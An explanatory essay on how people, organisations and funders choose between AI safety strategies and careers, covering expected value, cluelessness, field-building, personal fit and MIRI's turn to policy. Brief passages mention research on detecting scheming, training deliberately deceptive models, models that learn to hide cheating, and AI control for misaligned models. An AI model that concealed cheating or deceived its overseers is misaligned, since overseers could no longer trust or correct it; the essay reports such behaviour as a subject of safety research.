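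Open Philanthropy used the term "hits-based giving" for funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed well enough to make up for the rest. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $1 million. Three of them each do as much good as $50 million spent in an ordinary way, and the other 97 achieve nothing. The funder has done $150 million worth of good with $100 million.

Start-up investors use the same reasoning, but the most they can lose is what they put in, whereas Tom's campaign could make the world worse. If two of the 97 failures each do as much harm as a hit does good, the total falls to $50 million, and the funder should have spent the money in the ordinary way. Investors also find out which companies succeeded. It is much harder to know which grant prevented a catastrophe, so funders can keep backing the wrong kind of long shot for years.

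### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Other people distrust any argument that relies on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, because such arguments can justify almost anything. Suppose a stranger asks for £5 and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, giving him £5 saves 1,000 lives in expectation. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and a simple way to avoid it is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold.

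But whether a probability falls below the threshold for ignoring it depends on how people group their decisions. Suppose a driver has a one in a million chance of a serious crash on each trip. If she judges each trip separately, she might ignore the risk every time and never wear a seat belt, even though she has about a 5% chance of a serious crash over 50,000 trips.

The threshold doesn't favour Ruth's project either. Her 30% is the chance that the project reduces the risk at all. The chance that it prevents a catastrophe is 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. Tom's campaign has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a one in 20,000 chance of causing one. Anyone who ignores chances this small has no reason to choose either project as a way of preventing a catastrophe.

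A less drastic remedy is to trust an estimate less when the evidence for it is weak. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) think the case for trying to permanently improve humanity's values or institutions depends on "squishy" probabilities, about which reasonable people can disagree a great deal. They suggest starting out fairly confident that any choice has only an extremely small effect on humanity's long-term future, and revising this view only slightly when the evidence is ambiguous.

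Statisticians do something similar when they combine a noisy measurement with what they already know. If a typical project has an effect of about zero, the best guess for a particular project is

best guess = estimate × V / (V + E)

where V is how much projects vary in their true effects and E is how much the estimate is likely to be wrong (both are variances). Suppose V is 1. Tom's estimate is 10 on some scale, but it is very rough, with an E of 9, so the best guess is 10 × 1/10, or 1. Ruth's estimate is only 2, but it has an E of 0.25, so the best guess is 2 × 1/1.25, or 1.6. Ruth comes out ahead even though Tom's estimate was five times as high.

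The result depends heavily on V, which nobody has measured for safety projects. If V is 100, Tom's best guess is about 9.2 and Ruth's is about 2. So someone who assumes projects hardly differ will favour firm estimates, while someone who assumes a few projects are far better than the rest will favour Tom. Greaves and Tarsney also report the philosopher William MacAskill's point that the case for leaving such plans alone relies on equally squishy probabilities.

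### The wish to make a difference

Some people would choose Ruth's project because they would rather be fairly sure of helping a little than have a small chance of helping a lot. In *On the Desire to Make a Difference*, Hilary Greaves and three co-authors argue that wanting to make a difference isn't the same as wanting the world to go well. They show that the two can conflict when someone is cautious about risk.

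Suppose a flood is equally likely to hit the east or the west of a town. A movable barrier protects 100 people in the east, but it could protect 101 people in the west instead. Moving it is slightly better for the town, because a 50% chance of saving 101 people is better than a 50% chance of saving 100. But the person who moves it will either save 101 people or cause 100 deaths that the barrier would have prevented. Someone who badly wants to avoid making things worse will leave the barrier where it is.

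The same caution can lead to worse results when many people share it. Suppose 1,000 people each choose between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 200. If they all choose the certain option, they save 1,000 lives. If they all gamble, each person will probably save no one, but if their chances are independent, the group will save 2,000 lives on average and have about a 93% chance of saving more than 1,000.

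Ruth can at least expect to find out whether her technique works, which may keep her motivated and help her choose a better project next year. Those are good reasons to take the likely result seriously, but even a project that is likely to produce a useful finding may be unlikely to prevent harm.

### Not knowing whether the effects are good

All of these responses assume that people can at least roughly estimate how likely their work is to help. Greaves had questioned this in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. If someone helps a stranger across the road, the few seconds this takes may change whom the stranger meets and even who is born, with consequences for centuries. But there is no particular reason to expect those consequences to be good rather than bad, so it seems reasonable to ignore them.

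The choice is difficult when people have specific reasons on both sides and can't tell which are stronger. For example, the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster economic growth would reduce the risk of extinction by getting humanity through a dangerous period sooner. Greaves and Tarsney point out that if the values of powerful governments and companies are improving, faster growth might bring advanced AI before those values have improved enough. They find it unclear which effect is larger.

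Tom's campaign could have the same problem. If more researchers study how AI agents from different companies interact, they may learn how to prevent disasters, but companies may also use the results to deploy far more agents.

Some philosophers think people in this position should use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose Tom can say only that his chance of backfire is between 0.1% and 2%. The expected effect of his campaign then ranges from a reduction of 0.009 points to an increase of 0.01. Ruth's 0.003 falls inside that range, so neither project is better across all the probabilities Tom considers reasonable. In a series of essays in 2025, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued that people who care about all the consequences of their actions often face this problem, because they haven't thought of some important possibilities.

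This method can leave people who take it seriously with no guidance. If Ruth's range also includes zero, she can't use the method to determine whether testing her technique is better than doing nothing. The ends of the range are also hard to justify. If Tom can't defend 0.5% as his chance of backfire, it is unclear how he could defend 0.1% and 2% as the limits.

There is less reason to feel clueless about extinction itself. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord explains that extinction could happen soon, that it would be irreversible, and that people could prevent it. The effects of most actions may fade or change direction over the centuries, but extinction is permanent. This makes the stakes of Tom's campaign much clearer, though it doesn't show whether the campaign makes extinction more or less likely.

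One contributor to the discussion *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more* sees cluelessness as a reason to aim for something broad. (S-risks are risks of suffering on an enormous scale.) They would try to get humanity to a "Long Reflection", a period in which people think carefully about what they value before doing anything irreversible. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky expressed a reservation about a similar idea, that people should keep a government's options open when they don't know which policy is right. He said this isn't neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power later or how they will use those options.

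### Telephones in 1500

Beckstead thinks people who can't predict the future should choose work that relies less on predictions. He imagines someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants future people to communicate quickly over long distances. This person knows far too little to design a telephone and would do better to become a teacher or defend science against its political and religious enemies, so that later generations are better able to invent telephones and use them well.

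The EA Forum's reference page on broad and narrow interventions collects similar arguments from other writers. Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman in 1500 who spends his life studying the Devil to prevent the end of the world. He would have helped more by contributing to economic growth or science, which eventually gave people vaccines and the wealth to pay for protection against real dangers. Brian Tomasik thinks an altruist in 1800 would almost certainly have chosen the wrong specific issue, but might have guessed that peace and good institutions would matter.

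These examples leave out how close the technology was. By the 1870s, designing a telephone was an excellent way to help people communicate over long distances. So Beckstead's argument is strong for dangers that are centuries away, but much weaker for AI if people can already study early versions of the systems they worry about.

How far ahead people can usefully predict is disputed. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, takes a fairly favourable view of past forecasts. Dan Luu, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, argues that the record is quite bad and that this counts against current efforts to plan for the distant future.

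Part of the difficulty is deciding which predictions came true. The science fiction writer Robert Heinlein predicted in 1949 that space travel was much less than fifty years away. One of Karnofsky's readers complained that a scorer had marked this prediction as false, although people reached space in 1961. According to an article from Coefficient Giving, most arguments on either side are anecdotal, since each writer lists a few forecasts that turned out well or badly. A proper test would take at least ten years.

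Ord gives two replies to Beckstead's argument, both reported on the EA Forum. He argues first that most extinction risk now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. Targeted work in 1500 had nothing comparable to aim at, so its poor record is weak evidence about targeted work today. His second reply is that broad efforts already receive tens of thousands of times as much money as targeted ones.

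With logarithmic returns, an extra pound does less good the more funding an area already has. If schools, science and diplomacy receive 10,000 times as much as work on specific risks, an extra pound increases their funding by a proportion 10,000 times smaller. Doubling the broad work would therefore have to reduce the risk 10,000 times as much as doubling the targeted work for the extra pound to do equally well. 80,000 Hours' *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017) gives neglect as a reason for funding work that specifically benefits future generations, so Beckstead's case for such work partly resembles Ord's.

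Some broad work is neglected too. Greaves and Tarsney think that many people have worked on improving values and institutions for thousands of years, while few work on long-range forecasting. They also cite a proposal to bring every country's health system up to the minimum international standard for detecting and responding to outbreaks, which more than half of countries don't meet. On most of the risk estimates its proposers considered, it would save more lives per dollar than handing out bed nets, even if its only benefit were a lower chance of extinction from a pandemic.

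Both arguments bear less directly on the choice between Ruth and Tom. The enormous funding gap Ord describes is between AI safety and things like education, not between two kinds of AI safety. Beckstead's argument gives Tom some support, because a researcher Tom recruits can change topic when the technology changes, while Ruth's technique may become useless. But Tom also relies on a prediction, since he wants people to move to the specific problem of interacting agents. A general training programme would need fewer predictions than either Ruth's or Tom's approach.

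### When several people can act alone

Another problem with actions that affect a whole field is that anyone can take them without asking the others. Suppose ten people are each deciding whether to send a new minister a blunt warning about extinction. The warning would do more harm than good, and each person independently has a 90% chance of realising this. If only one person could send it, the chance of a mistake would be 10%. With ten people, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that somebody sends it is about 65%.

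When any one of several people can take an action alone, the person who acts is the one most optimistic about it, and the more people there are, the more likely that person is to be wrong. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when no one is careless or selfish.

If the ten people voted and accepted the majority's decision, the chance of sending the harmful warning would fall to about one in 7,000. In practice the chance would be higher, because people in a small field read the same essays and tend to make the same mistakes. Giving everyone a veto would be too cautious. If the warning were a good idea and each person had a 90% chance of recognizing that, there would be a 65% chance that somebody blocked it.

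This is more of a problem for Tom than for Ruth, because ten bad experiments mostly waste effort, while one bad meeting with a minister can make everyone else's work harder. But narrow researchers face the same problem when deciding whether to publish something dangerous, such as a reliable way to make a model help with a biological weapon, because one publication is enough to make it public.

### Why spread the effort?

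Since nobody knows which approach is best, it seems natural for the field to try several. Hendrycks and Woodside compared this to investing in more than one company, and thought the field had once put far too much effort into reinforcement learning. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, accepts that variety is probably good, but thinks the investment comparison gives the wrong reason for it.

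Investors accept a lower average return in exchange for less variation, because losing half their savings hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. Nanda says safety work aims instead to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible. Suppose the risk is 20%. One project would certainly cut it to 19%, and another is equally likely to cut it to 18% or leave it at 20%. With either project, the overall chance of a catastrophe is 19%, so there is no reason to give up expected impact for the steadier one.

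The better reason to diversify is that returns usually diminish. Suppose n researchers on approach A reduce the risk by √n points, and n researchers on approach B reduce it by half as much. If all 100 researchers work on A, they reduce the risk by 10 points. If 80 work on A and 20 on B, they reduce it by about 11.2 points (8.94 from A and 2.24 from B). The split does better because the first 20 researchers on B add more than the last 20 would on A, even though B is the weaker approach.

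If returns didn't diminish, the field should put everyone on A. It might also need to concentrate its effort if the approaches are bridges in Bailey's sense, since ten half-finished bridges are worth nothing. Nanda thinks that a new approach often has increasing returns at first, because doing research completely alone is very hard, and that it isn't obvious when returns start to diminish. People also learn which approaches are promising by trying them, and they do better work on problems that suit them. Nanda says he is much more productive at interpretability than at anything else he has tried.

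So Ruth and Tom don't have to agree on which strategy is better in general. Ruth could believe that systemic work is more valuable on average and still be right to continue, if a lot of people are already doing it and few are testing her technique. (How real funders divide their money is a separate matter.)

### How often AI work backfires

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked how confident someone could be that a well-defined safety project would do more good than harm. He thought the odds might be 60/40 for work like interpretability and security, judged 20 to 50 years later. Karnofsky thought the odds for a single project were "worse than 51/49" when its effects on the very long-run future were included.

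Karnofsky gave many examples of how good work might do harm. A method for detecting whether an AI is scheming could draw people away from another method that would have worked. The detection method might also persuade a company that the problem is solved, or make it easier for a small group to seize power with an obedient AI. Karnofsky had also heard of people who did great safety work but really annoyed someone in the process. He also raised the dilemma Ngo described, which arises because most work that touches policy makes control of AI either more centralised or less. Even a purely technical result can influence policy by making alignment look easy or hard.

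If a project could do equal amounts of good or harm, a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of harming give it an expected value of 2% of the size of its effect. Odds of 60/40 raise that to 20%. A project with 60/40 odds therefore has the same expected value as one with 51/49 odds and ten times the effect. This could favour narrow work considerably, provided its odds are better.

Karnofsky accepts that 60/40 is more reasonable when people hope for a smaller impact, but says that those who want a small, reliable benefit should perhaps work on farm animal welfare or global poverty. By his reasoning, Ruth doesn't get better odds just because she tests one model. She hopes to help prevent a global catastrophe, and a technique that helps with that could also add to false confidence.

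Wiblin found it odd that doubling all the work in the field could be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky replied that mistakes partly cancel out when many people act. Suppose projects are independent, and each has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm. The chance that more projects help than harm is about 54% with 100 projects and about 98% with 10,000. But if each project has only a 50.1% chance of helping, the chance with 10,000 projects is about 58%.

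Mistakes don't cancel out when many people make the same one. *When is AI safety research harmful?* describes a mistake that could affect most of the field: making AI useful enough for companies to deploy before it is safe (the "ditch of danger" again). A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* says, without giving figures, that much past safety research did harm this way because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development.

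The student behind that estimate suggested adding a 10% chance that safety work raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise reduce it. That would lower the expected value by only a fifth, since 90% − 10% is 80%. Another reader pointed to a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in which a small alignment project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good, so the project has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. Users can change these default settings, which are much more favourable than Karnofsky's odds.

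People in the field may be poor judges of which figure to use. The contributor who recommended a Long Reflection warned that people who have made AI safety their career, as the contributor has, are probably biased towards thinking it does more good than harm. Karnofsky's view could also be convenient for him, since he works for a company that some critics consider harmful, and he thinks almost everyone else's work might be harmful too.

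The commenter who thought past research had done harm cared little about the exact percentage, and thought people shouldn't start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why earlier work was harmful and how theirs will be different. Ruth could at least try to do this for inoculation prompting. If she expects it mainly to remove faults that keep companies from releasing a model, she has a specific reason to worry, and she could test whether the remaining hidden faults are more dangerous than the ones it removes.

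## How do these arguments bear on a choice of career?

Estimates of impact are too rough to rank Ruth's project against Tom's, but people still have to pick a job. They know much more about what they are good at and who will hire them than about the odds of a catastrophe. Facts like these sometimes settle the choice even when the argument about strategy is unresolved.

### Thirty-nine projects

For years, well-defined jobs in AI safety were hard to find. Karnofsky recalled in his interview with 80,000 Hours that around 2016 people mostly either tried to persuade others to care or did very conceptual research, because no AI system was capable enough to be worth testing. When he wrote a series of essays about how important this century might be, he described one as a call to vigilance because he had no actions to recommend.

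By July 2025 he thought the situation had reversed, and listed 39 projects he wanted people to do. For example, researchers can train a model to be deceptive and then test ways of detecting the deception. Security engineers can stop people, or other AIs, from giving a new model a secret loyalty during its training. Someone with no technical background can find out how many people say they are in love with an AI, and draft policies that discourage such attachments. Some months before the first papers on Ruth's technique came out, he also described it as an idea that apparently worked to some extent.

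In jobs like these, a person has a manager, a goal and a fair chance of finding out whether the work succeeded. Success is harder to judge in some of the other projects on the list. Wiblin was surprised to hear Karnofsky call the welfare of AI models a tractable area, since nobody knows whether a model can have bad experiences. Karnofsky replied that people could still work out practical measures, such as letting a model end a conversation. It is easy to check whether that feature works, but harder to tell if it helps anyone.

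Karnofsky said the list covered only work he knew about as an employee of an AI company. He advised collecting several options that might each be the best and then, because estimates of impact are so noisy, choosing the one where you would thrive. He worries when people force themselves into jobs they hate because of a theory that the impact is high.

### One hour that leads to many

80,000 Hours would advise many of the same people to go into field-building, because an hour of it may enable many hours of direct work. Suppose an organiser spends 300 hours on a course, and one student then does two years of safety work that they would not otherwise have done. That is about 3,600 hours, or 12 for each hour the organiser spent.

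Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving applies this reasoning to people who already have good offers. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), she argues that many of the people whom METR, Anthropic's safety teams and similar groups are now hiring would have more impact if they founded or joined a field-building organisation instead. She relies partly on her team's surveys, which can't show what people would have done otherwise.

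One commenter on Bergal's post objected that newcomers may finish their training too late. The commenter expects extremely capable AI around 2028 and would already put less effort into reaching beginners. Another commenter replied that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research anyway. In the second commenter's view, most alignment research, like most work in any field, achieves little, and people do more good by helping others understand what is at stake.

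If that is right, it counts against both Ruth's career and a course that mainly produces more people like her, because twelve hours of useless research are worth no more than one. It is more favourable to a programme that trains policy staff or journalists. The commenter gave no figures, though, and someone choosing a job needs to know whether their own research would be in the useful minority.

Field-builders also risk losing touch with the work they prepare people for. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* describes an "air gap" between the generalists who run fellowships and the researchers at the cutting edge, which widens as the programmes grow. Its writer has heard people compare the field to a pyramid scheme, because the easiest way to earn a living in it is to encourage others to join, but doesn't think anyone is acting in bad faith.

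### When fit outweighs strategy

Suppose Leila thinks a typical year of field-building does three times as much good as a typical year of interpretability research. She gets four times as much done as a typical researcher, but only half as much as a typical field-builder. If a typical year of research is worth 1, a year of her research is worth 1 × 4 = 4, and a year of her field-building is worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. She should do the research, even though she thinks field-building typically does more good.

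Personal fit matters more than strategy here because Leila is eight times better suited to research, while her preferred strategy is only three times better. Differences of that size between people are plausible in some kinds of work. 80,000 Hours says top performers are often considerably more productive than their colleagues, and uses this as an argument for recruiting them.

Leila's threefold estimate is also the less reliable of the two numbers. If its likely error is as large as the real variation between areas, the correction for rough estimates halves its logarithm, which reduces three to √3, or about 1.7. She may also be wrong about her talents, but she can find out by spending a few weeks on each kind of work.

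Being four times as productive in a job that fits doesn't help if the work is worthless, and it does more damage if the work is harmful. People can also mistake an easy problem for one that suits them. The newcomer in Wentworth's story who got quick results from studying debate probably felt well suited to it. So Karnofsky's advice works best after someone has ruled out the options they have good reason to think are useless.

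### What people find out along the way

| Path | What a person can learn within months | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experiments | Whether a method changed a model's behaviour | Whether it will work on more dangerous models |
| Courses and fellowships | Whether participants liked them, and what jobs they took | What the participants would have done otherwise |
| Advising companies | What informed people object to, and whether a company adopts the idea | Whether it would have done so anyway |
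| Public campaigns | Who signs, speaks or votes | Whether supporters will stay when it costs them something |

Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours disagree about the second row. 80,000 Hours says field-building gives fast, concrete feedback, because organisers can survey the people they reach and improve the next course. Karnofsky recalls that when he funded such work at Open Philanthropy, nobody really knew who had joined the field, why, or whether that was good, so he could only offer an opinion when he told a colleague they had done a good job. Both can be right, because a survey can help an organiser improve a course without showing whether the course reduces any risk.

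Technical feedback can mislead in a similar way. Karnofsky pointed out that training a model to cheat less might only teach it to hide its cheating. He thinks today's models are unreliable enough for researchers to set some upper bounds on how much of this is happening, but doing so will become harder as models improve.

### Who corrects the mistakes?

A person's job also affects whom they regularly argue with. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research divides people who worry about AI into moderates and radicals. Moderates, including Shlegeris, look for cheap measures that AI companies might adopt and try to get the companies to spend slightly more on safety. Radicals campaign for costly restrictions on how anyone develops AI.

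Shlegeris argues that moderates have an important advantage because their audience knows the subject. If he bluffs, the staff of an AI company notice and think less of him. They attack the weak points in his arguments, and he often changes his mind. Radicals have to think about what will grab attention, because they mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and have little time. They get less practice at defending the details and may become sloppy without noticing. He adds that this is not a strong reason to believe moderates are right about strategy.

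Several people in the discussion thought Shlegeris had left out the drawbacks. One pointed out that physicists have an even better-informed audience, which is no reason for someone worried about AI to become a physicist. Moderates may get good feedback partly because they have chosen easier questions, which is the streetlight problem again. Another said that the corrections come from people with their own blind spots, so a moderate gradually accepts whatever company staff take for granted. People also find it harder to think badly of those they know and like. Shlegeris had already accepted that working with company staff can make people too friendly to the companies. Someone else noted that moderates mostly meet safety researchers, not the people racing to build more capable models.

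The most interesting reply was that demands for detail can keep a large claim from being considered, even if it is correct. Suppose someone claims that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Nobody can test this by experiment, so the argument has to be broad. A listener used to technical work finds one step that isn't quite right, decides that the speaker doesn't understand the subject, and goes back to smaller questions. The speaker thinks the faulty step doesn't affect the conclusion, but getting every detail right might take ten years.

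Another commenter answered that people who like abstract arguments often fail because they ignore details. Both things happen, and in a particular case it usually helps to ask whether the conclusion would still hold if the disputed step were false, since if it would, the objection doesn't affect it.

Yudkowsky thought moderates had already failed a test with a 2020 report, popular at Open Philanthropy, that put the median date for advanced AI at about 2050. He said people had believed it because it sounded moderate. Others objected that the report had given roughly a 25% chance of advanced AI by 2040. They also distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate strategies, since someone can expect a disaster soon and still choose to ask companies for small changes.

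When a commenter asked Shlegeris what his approach had achieved, he named AI control, safeguards designed to work even if a model is misaligned. Companies now research it and, to some extent, plan to use it. The commenter suspected the companies would have done so anyway, because the basic idea is obvious. Shlegeris thinks working out the details and pushing for them made a big difference to the companies' plans, but neither could prove their view.

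People can get most of this benefit without becoming moderates. One commenter imagined a woman who donates to a campaign for a pause but still cares whether well-informed opponents consider her well informed, and tries to state their views as accurately as they would. Tom could do the same by asking three people who study single models to criticise his essay before he sends it to a funder.

### A few people who watch the whole problem

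If most people choose by fit, some important jobs may attract nobody. *Path to Victory* (2026), by a co-leader of the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, proposes a division of labour to deal with this. A few people take "heroic responsibility" for the whole problem, meaning they treat any part that nobody else is going to solve as their job. Everyone else picks one thing and does it well, and the first group combines the results into a working plan.

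The writer lists six things that would have to happen:

1. More people seriously ask themselves whether they would take on the whole problem.
2. They are honest about whether they can. The writer concluded that he could not, and warns that too much responsibility will crush people.
3. Some training programmes aim for a proportion of their graduates to take the larger role.
4. Those who choose a small piece still choose it carefully, along the lines Wentworth recommends.
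5. Everyone reviews their plan at sensible intervals, but not constantly.
6. People are open about how their work is going and what it actually covers.

The last condition matters most, because the plan can fail if people wrongly believe that someone is dealing with a problem. Suppose twelve problems all need attention, and people in the field believe that someone is dealing with each one. If each belief has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that every problem has someone dealing with it is 0.95¹², or about 54%. At 99% each, it rises to about 89%.

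The writer's remedy is for people to admit even possible blind spots. A fellowship could say, for example, that it may rely too much on credentials when selecting applicants. The post includes several criticisms that the writer generated with ChatGPT. In one, ChatGPT argued that honesty isn't enough because people gain by appearing competent, and suggested independent reviews and public criteria for what counts as covering a problem. That seems right, and it would give a careful person who doesn't want a heroic role something useful to do.

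The few might also disagree with one another, as in the conflict Ngo described over central control of AI. The writer sympathises most with a different complaint, that this would have been a great plan in 2022. The plan also leaves open what any particular person should work on, though a footnote allows people to take full responsibility for a smaller problem. Ruth might take responsibility for stopping models from cheating in training, using whatever technique works.

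### What experts said in 2023 and early 2024

Experienced people did not agree on a strategy that newcomers could adopt. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR AI, draws on interviews conducted between March 2023 and February 2024 with 17 people in the field. Asked what might prevent a disaster, they talked most about technical solutions, a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI. They were most excited about interpretability, tests of models' behaviour, and governance research.

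They agreed even less about the field's mistakes. Some thought it had relied too much on theoretical arguments or put people off with extreme views. Others mentioned its support for the leading AI companies, its past neglect of policy, or its calls for an unhelpful pause. A handful disagreed with the aim of the interviews because they thought people in AI safety spent too much time on theories of impact.

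These interviews predate most of the projects on Karnofsky's list, so they are now a historical record. The interviewer warned that the sample was not representative and included nobody from MIRI, an organisation that several respondents criticised. But one argument still applies to a choice of career. Two people thought the field should prepare for dangerous AI that resembles current language models, however likely that was, because researchers can study those models now. On this view, people should deal with an immediate danger first, even though another may do more harm overall.

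How long people should spend thinking about impact depends on how long they will use the answer. Someone who spends two months comparing options for a one-year post has ten months left, so the comparison has to make the remaining work at least 20% more valuable to make up for the lost time. If the choice will last ten years, an improvement of about 1.7% is enough. It is therefore reasonable to think hard about impact at the start of a career, but repeating the process every year would be a waste of time.

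### Which jobs are hard to fill?

Newcomers seem to be crowding into research, as the estimate from Kairos and Constellation suggested, and leaving other jobs hard to fill. IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of a three-month fellowship, according to 80,000 Hours. When it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship, only a few qualified people applied.

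Research managers are also scarce. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* explains that the job requires some knowledge of the research as well as skill with people, and that those who have both usually want to do research themselves. A good manager doesn't need to be a great researcher, so an experienced project manager or executive coach may be suitable. The same article reports a shortage of executives.

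Organizations can have many applicants and still lack good candidates. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers reported trouble finding people who care deeply about the risk and can lead work with little supervision. An engineer might show this by making good design decisions on a large, complex system. Years of experience count, and so do a few impressive projects.

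For people who aren't ready yet, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) collects advice from 38 people who run organisations in the field. They recommended BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS.

All this evidence has weaknesses. 80,000 Hours and BlueDot both exist to bring people into the field, and employers may say they lack talent when they have described the job badly. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* blames part of the problem on organisations that can't define what they need. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of material published by late April, found many gaps and warns that the only available sources are often outdated or unreliable. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) uses three years of advertisements because people in the field rarely write down what they know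 about hiring. Advertisements show which skills employers ask for, but not how many good candidates apply.

### One engineer's decision

Hannah has spent two years building payment systems and has taken an introductory course in AI safety. She has two offers, one to build model-testing software at a non-profit, which is narrow work, and one to manage a fellowship.

She thinks a typical year of running the fellowship does twice as much good as a typical year of the engineering job. She also thinks she would be an unusually good engineer and a slightly weak manager. Only her advantage over the next candidate counts, so she asks both employers how good that person is. All the numbers are invented, and 1 means the output of a typical person in each job.

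| Job | Value of a typical year | Hannah's output | Next candidate's output | Difference she makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fellowship manager | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Fellowship manager, if the post would otherwise stay empty | 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 |

Based on the first two rows, Hannah should take the engineering job, though the margin is small. The calculation leaves out what the other candidates would do instead, but another reason for starting with engineering is that, according to 80,000 Hours, people find it easier to move from direct work to field-building than the other way round.

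She would change her mind in the case shown in the third row, where the fellowship has no other acceptable candidate and she would do nearly three times as much good there, even as a weak manager. The IAPS story suggests that a fellowship can lack other acceptable candidates, so she should ask about this first.

Next, she could check her estimate of her own ability. If she could manage the fellowship at 0.8 instead of 0.7, that job would be worth 0.6 and would be the better choice. To test this, she could teach one evening course before she answers, and ask the organisers whether they would have her back. The result would also change if the engineering job had a runner-up almost as good as she is, or if she came to believe that a year of running the fellowship was worth more than two and a half years of engineering. Someone who thinks most technical safety work achieves little probably already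 believes the latter.

Her choice also depends on how soon she expects AI to do most research. If she expects that within two years, a fellowship that turns students into researchers loses much of its value. The engineering job may lose value too if it consists of running experiments that agents can already run, so she should ask whether she would be designing the tests. If both offers fall through, she could spend a few months building a test that some safety team needs, which would give the next employer evidence that she can lead a project on her own.

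## How do organisations and funders choose?

An organisation faces much the same choice as Hannah, but switching is harder because it has hired staff for one kind of work, raised money from donors for that work, and built a reputation that may count for little in other work. Anthropic, MIRI and an interpretability team at Google DeepMind have all publicly explained how they chose.

### MIRI turns from research to a treaty

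MIRI had changed direction before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It began its last big technical programme in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

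In 2023 MIRI made policy and communication its priority. According to MIRI (2024), it did so because its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public had taken the danger more seriously than they expected. For example, an article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the leader of the US Senate opened a meeting on AI by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

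Until then, MIRI had thought an international halt so difficult that a technical solution looked more likely. It now thought a halt was more likely, though it still called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us". Both chances are very small, and it is hard to be confident about which is larger.

MIRI's new goal is to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. If governments won't agree to that yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development later. Its governance team compared four futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) and judged that all except the shutdown carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

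The case was weakest on MIRI's own advantages. A staff member dissented in the 2024 announcement, arguing that in the medium to long term MIRI was better at research than at persuasion. This person thought officials and AI companies mainly lacked strong technical arguments, which few organisations could supply. One reader predicted that MIRI would fail at politics but succeed in talking people out of technical research. MIRI has partly addressed the staff member's objection by having technical staff work on questions a treaty would raise, such as how to monitor the chips that train large models.

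The change affected what MIRI spends money on much more than how much it spends. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. Its central projection for 2026 was about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which is now largely about governance.

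In 2024, MIRI didn't know whether the people who had paid for alignment research would pay for this. Its December 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years, raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. More than half of the roughly 350 donors were new. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, which roughly tripled its reserves. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is also Coefficient Giving's main funder.

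So far, the main result has been attention. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list, and their interviews have had millions of views. MIRI says members of Congress told it the book had influenced them, but that it is too early to judge how much of this will lead to action. Its governance team has drafted a treaty, and MIRI's newsletter *Announcing* (2026) reports that six papers were accepted for a technical workshop.

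MIRI's main demand has also become more common. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. MIRI's influence on this is hard to judge, because ControlAI and others were asking for similar things and events at AI companies that summer had been alarming. In the same week as the Sanders and Casar proposal, President Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence and not rein it in, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

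### Google DeepMind's team stops trying to understand everything

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to hope to reverse-engineer AI models. One of its tools was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person would recognise, such as a language or a lie.

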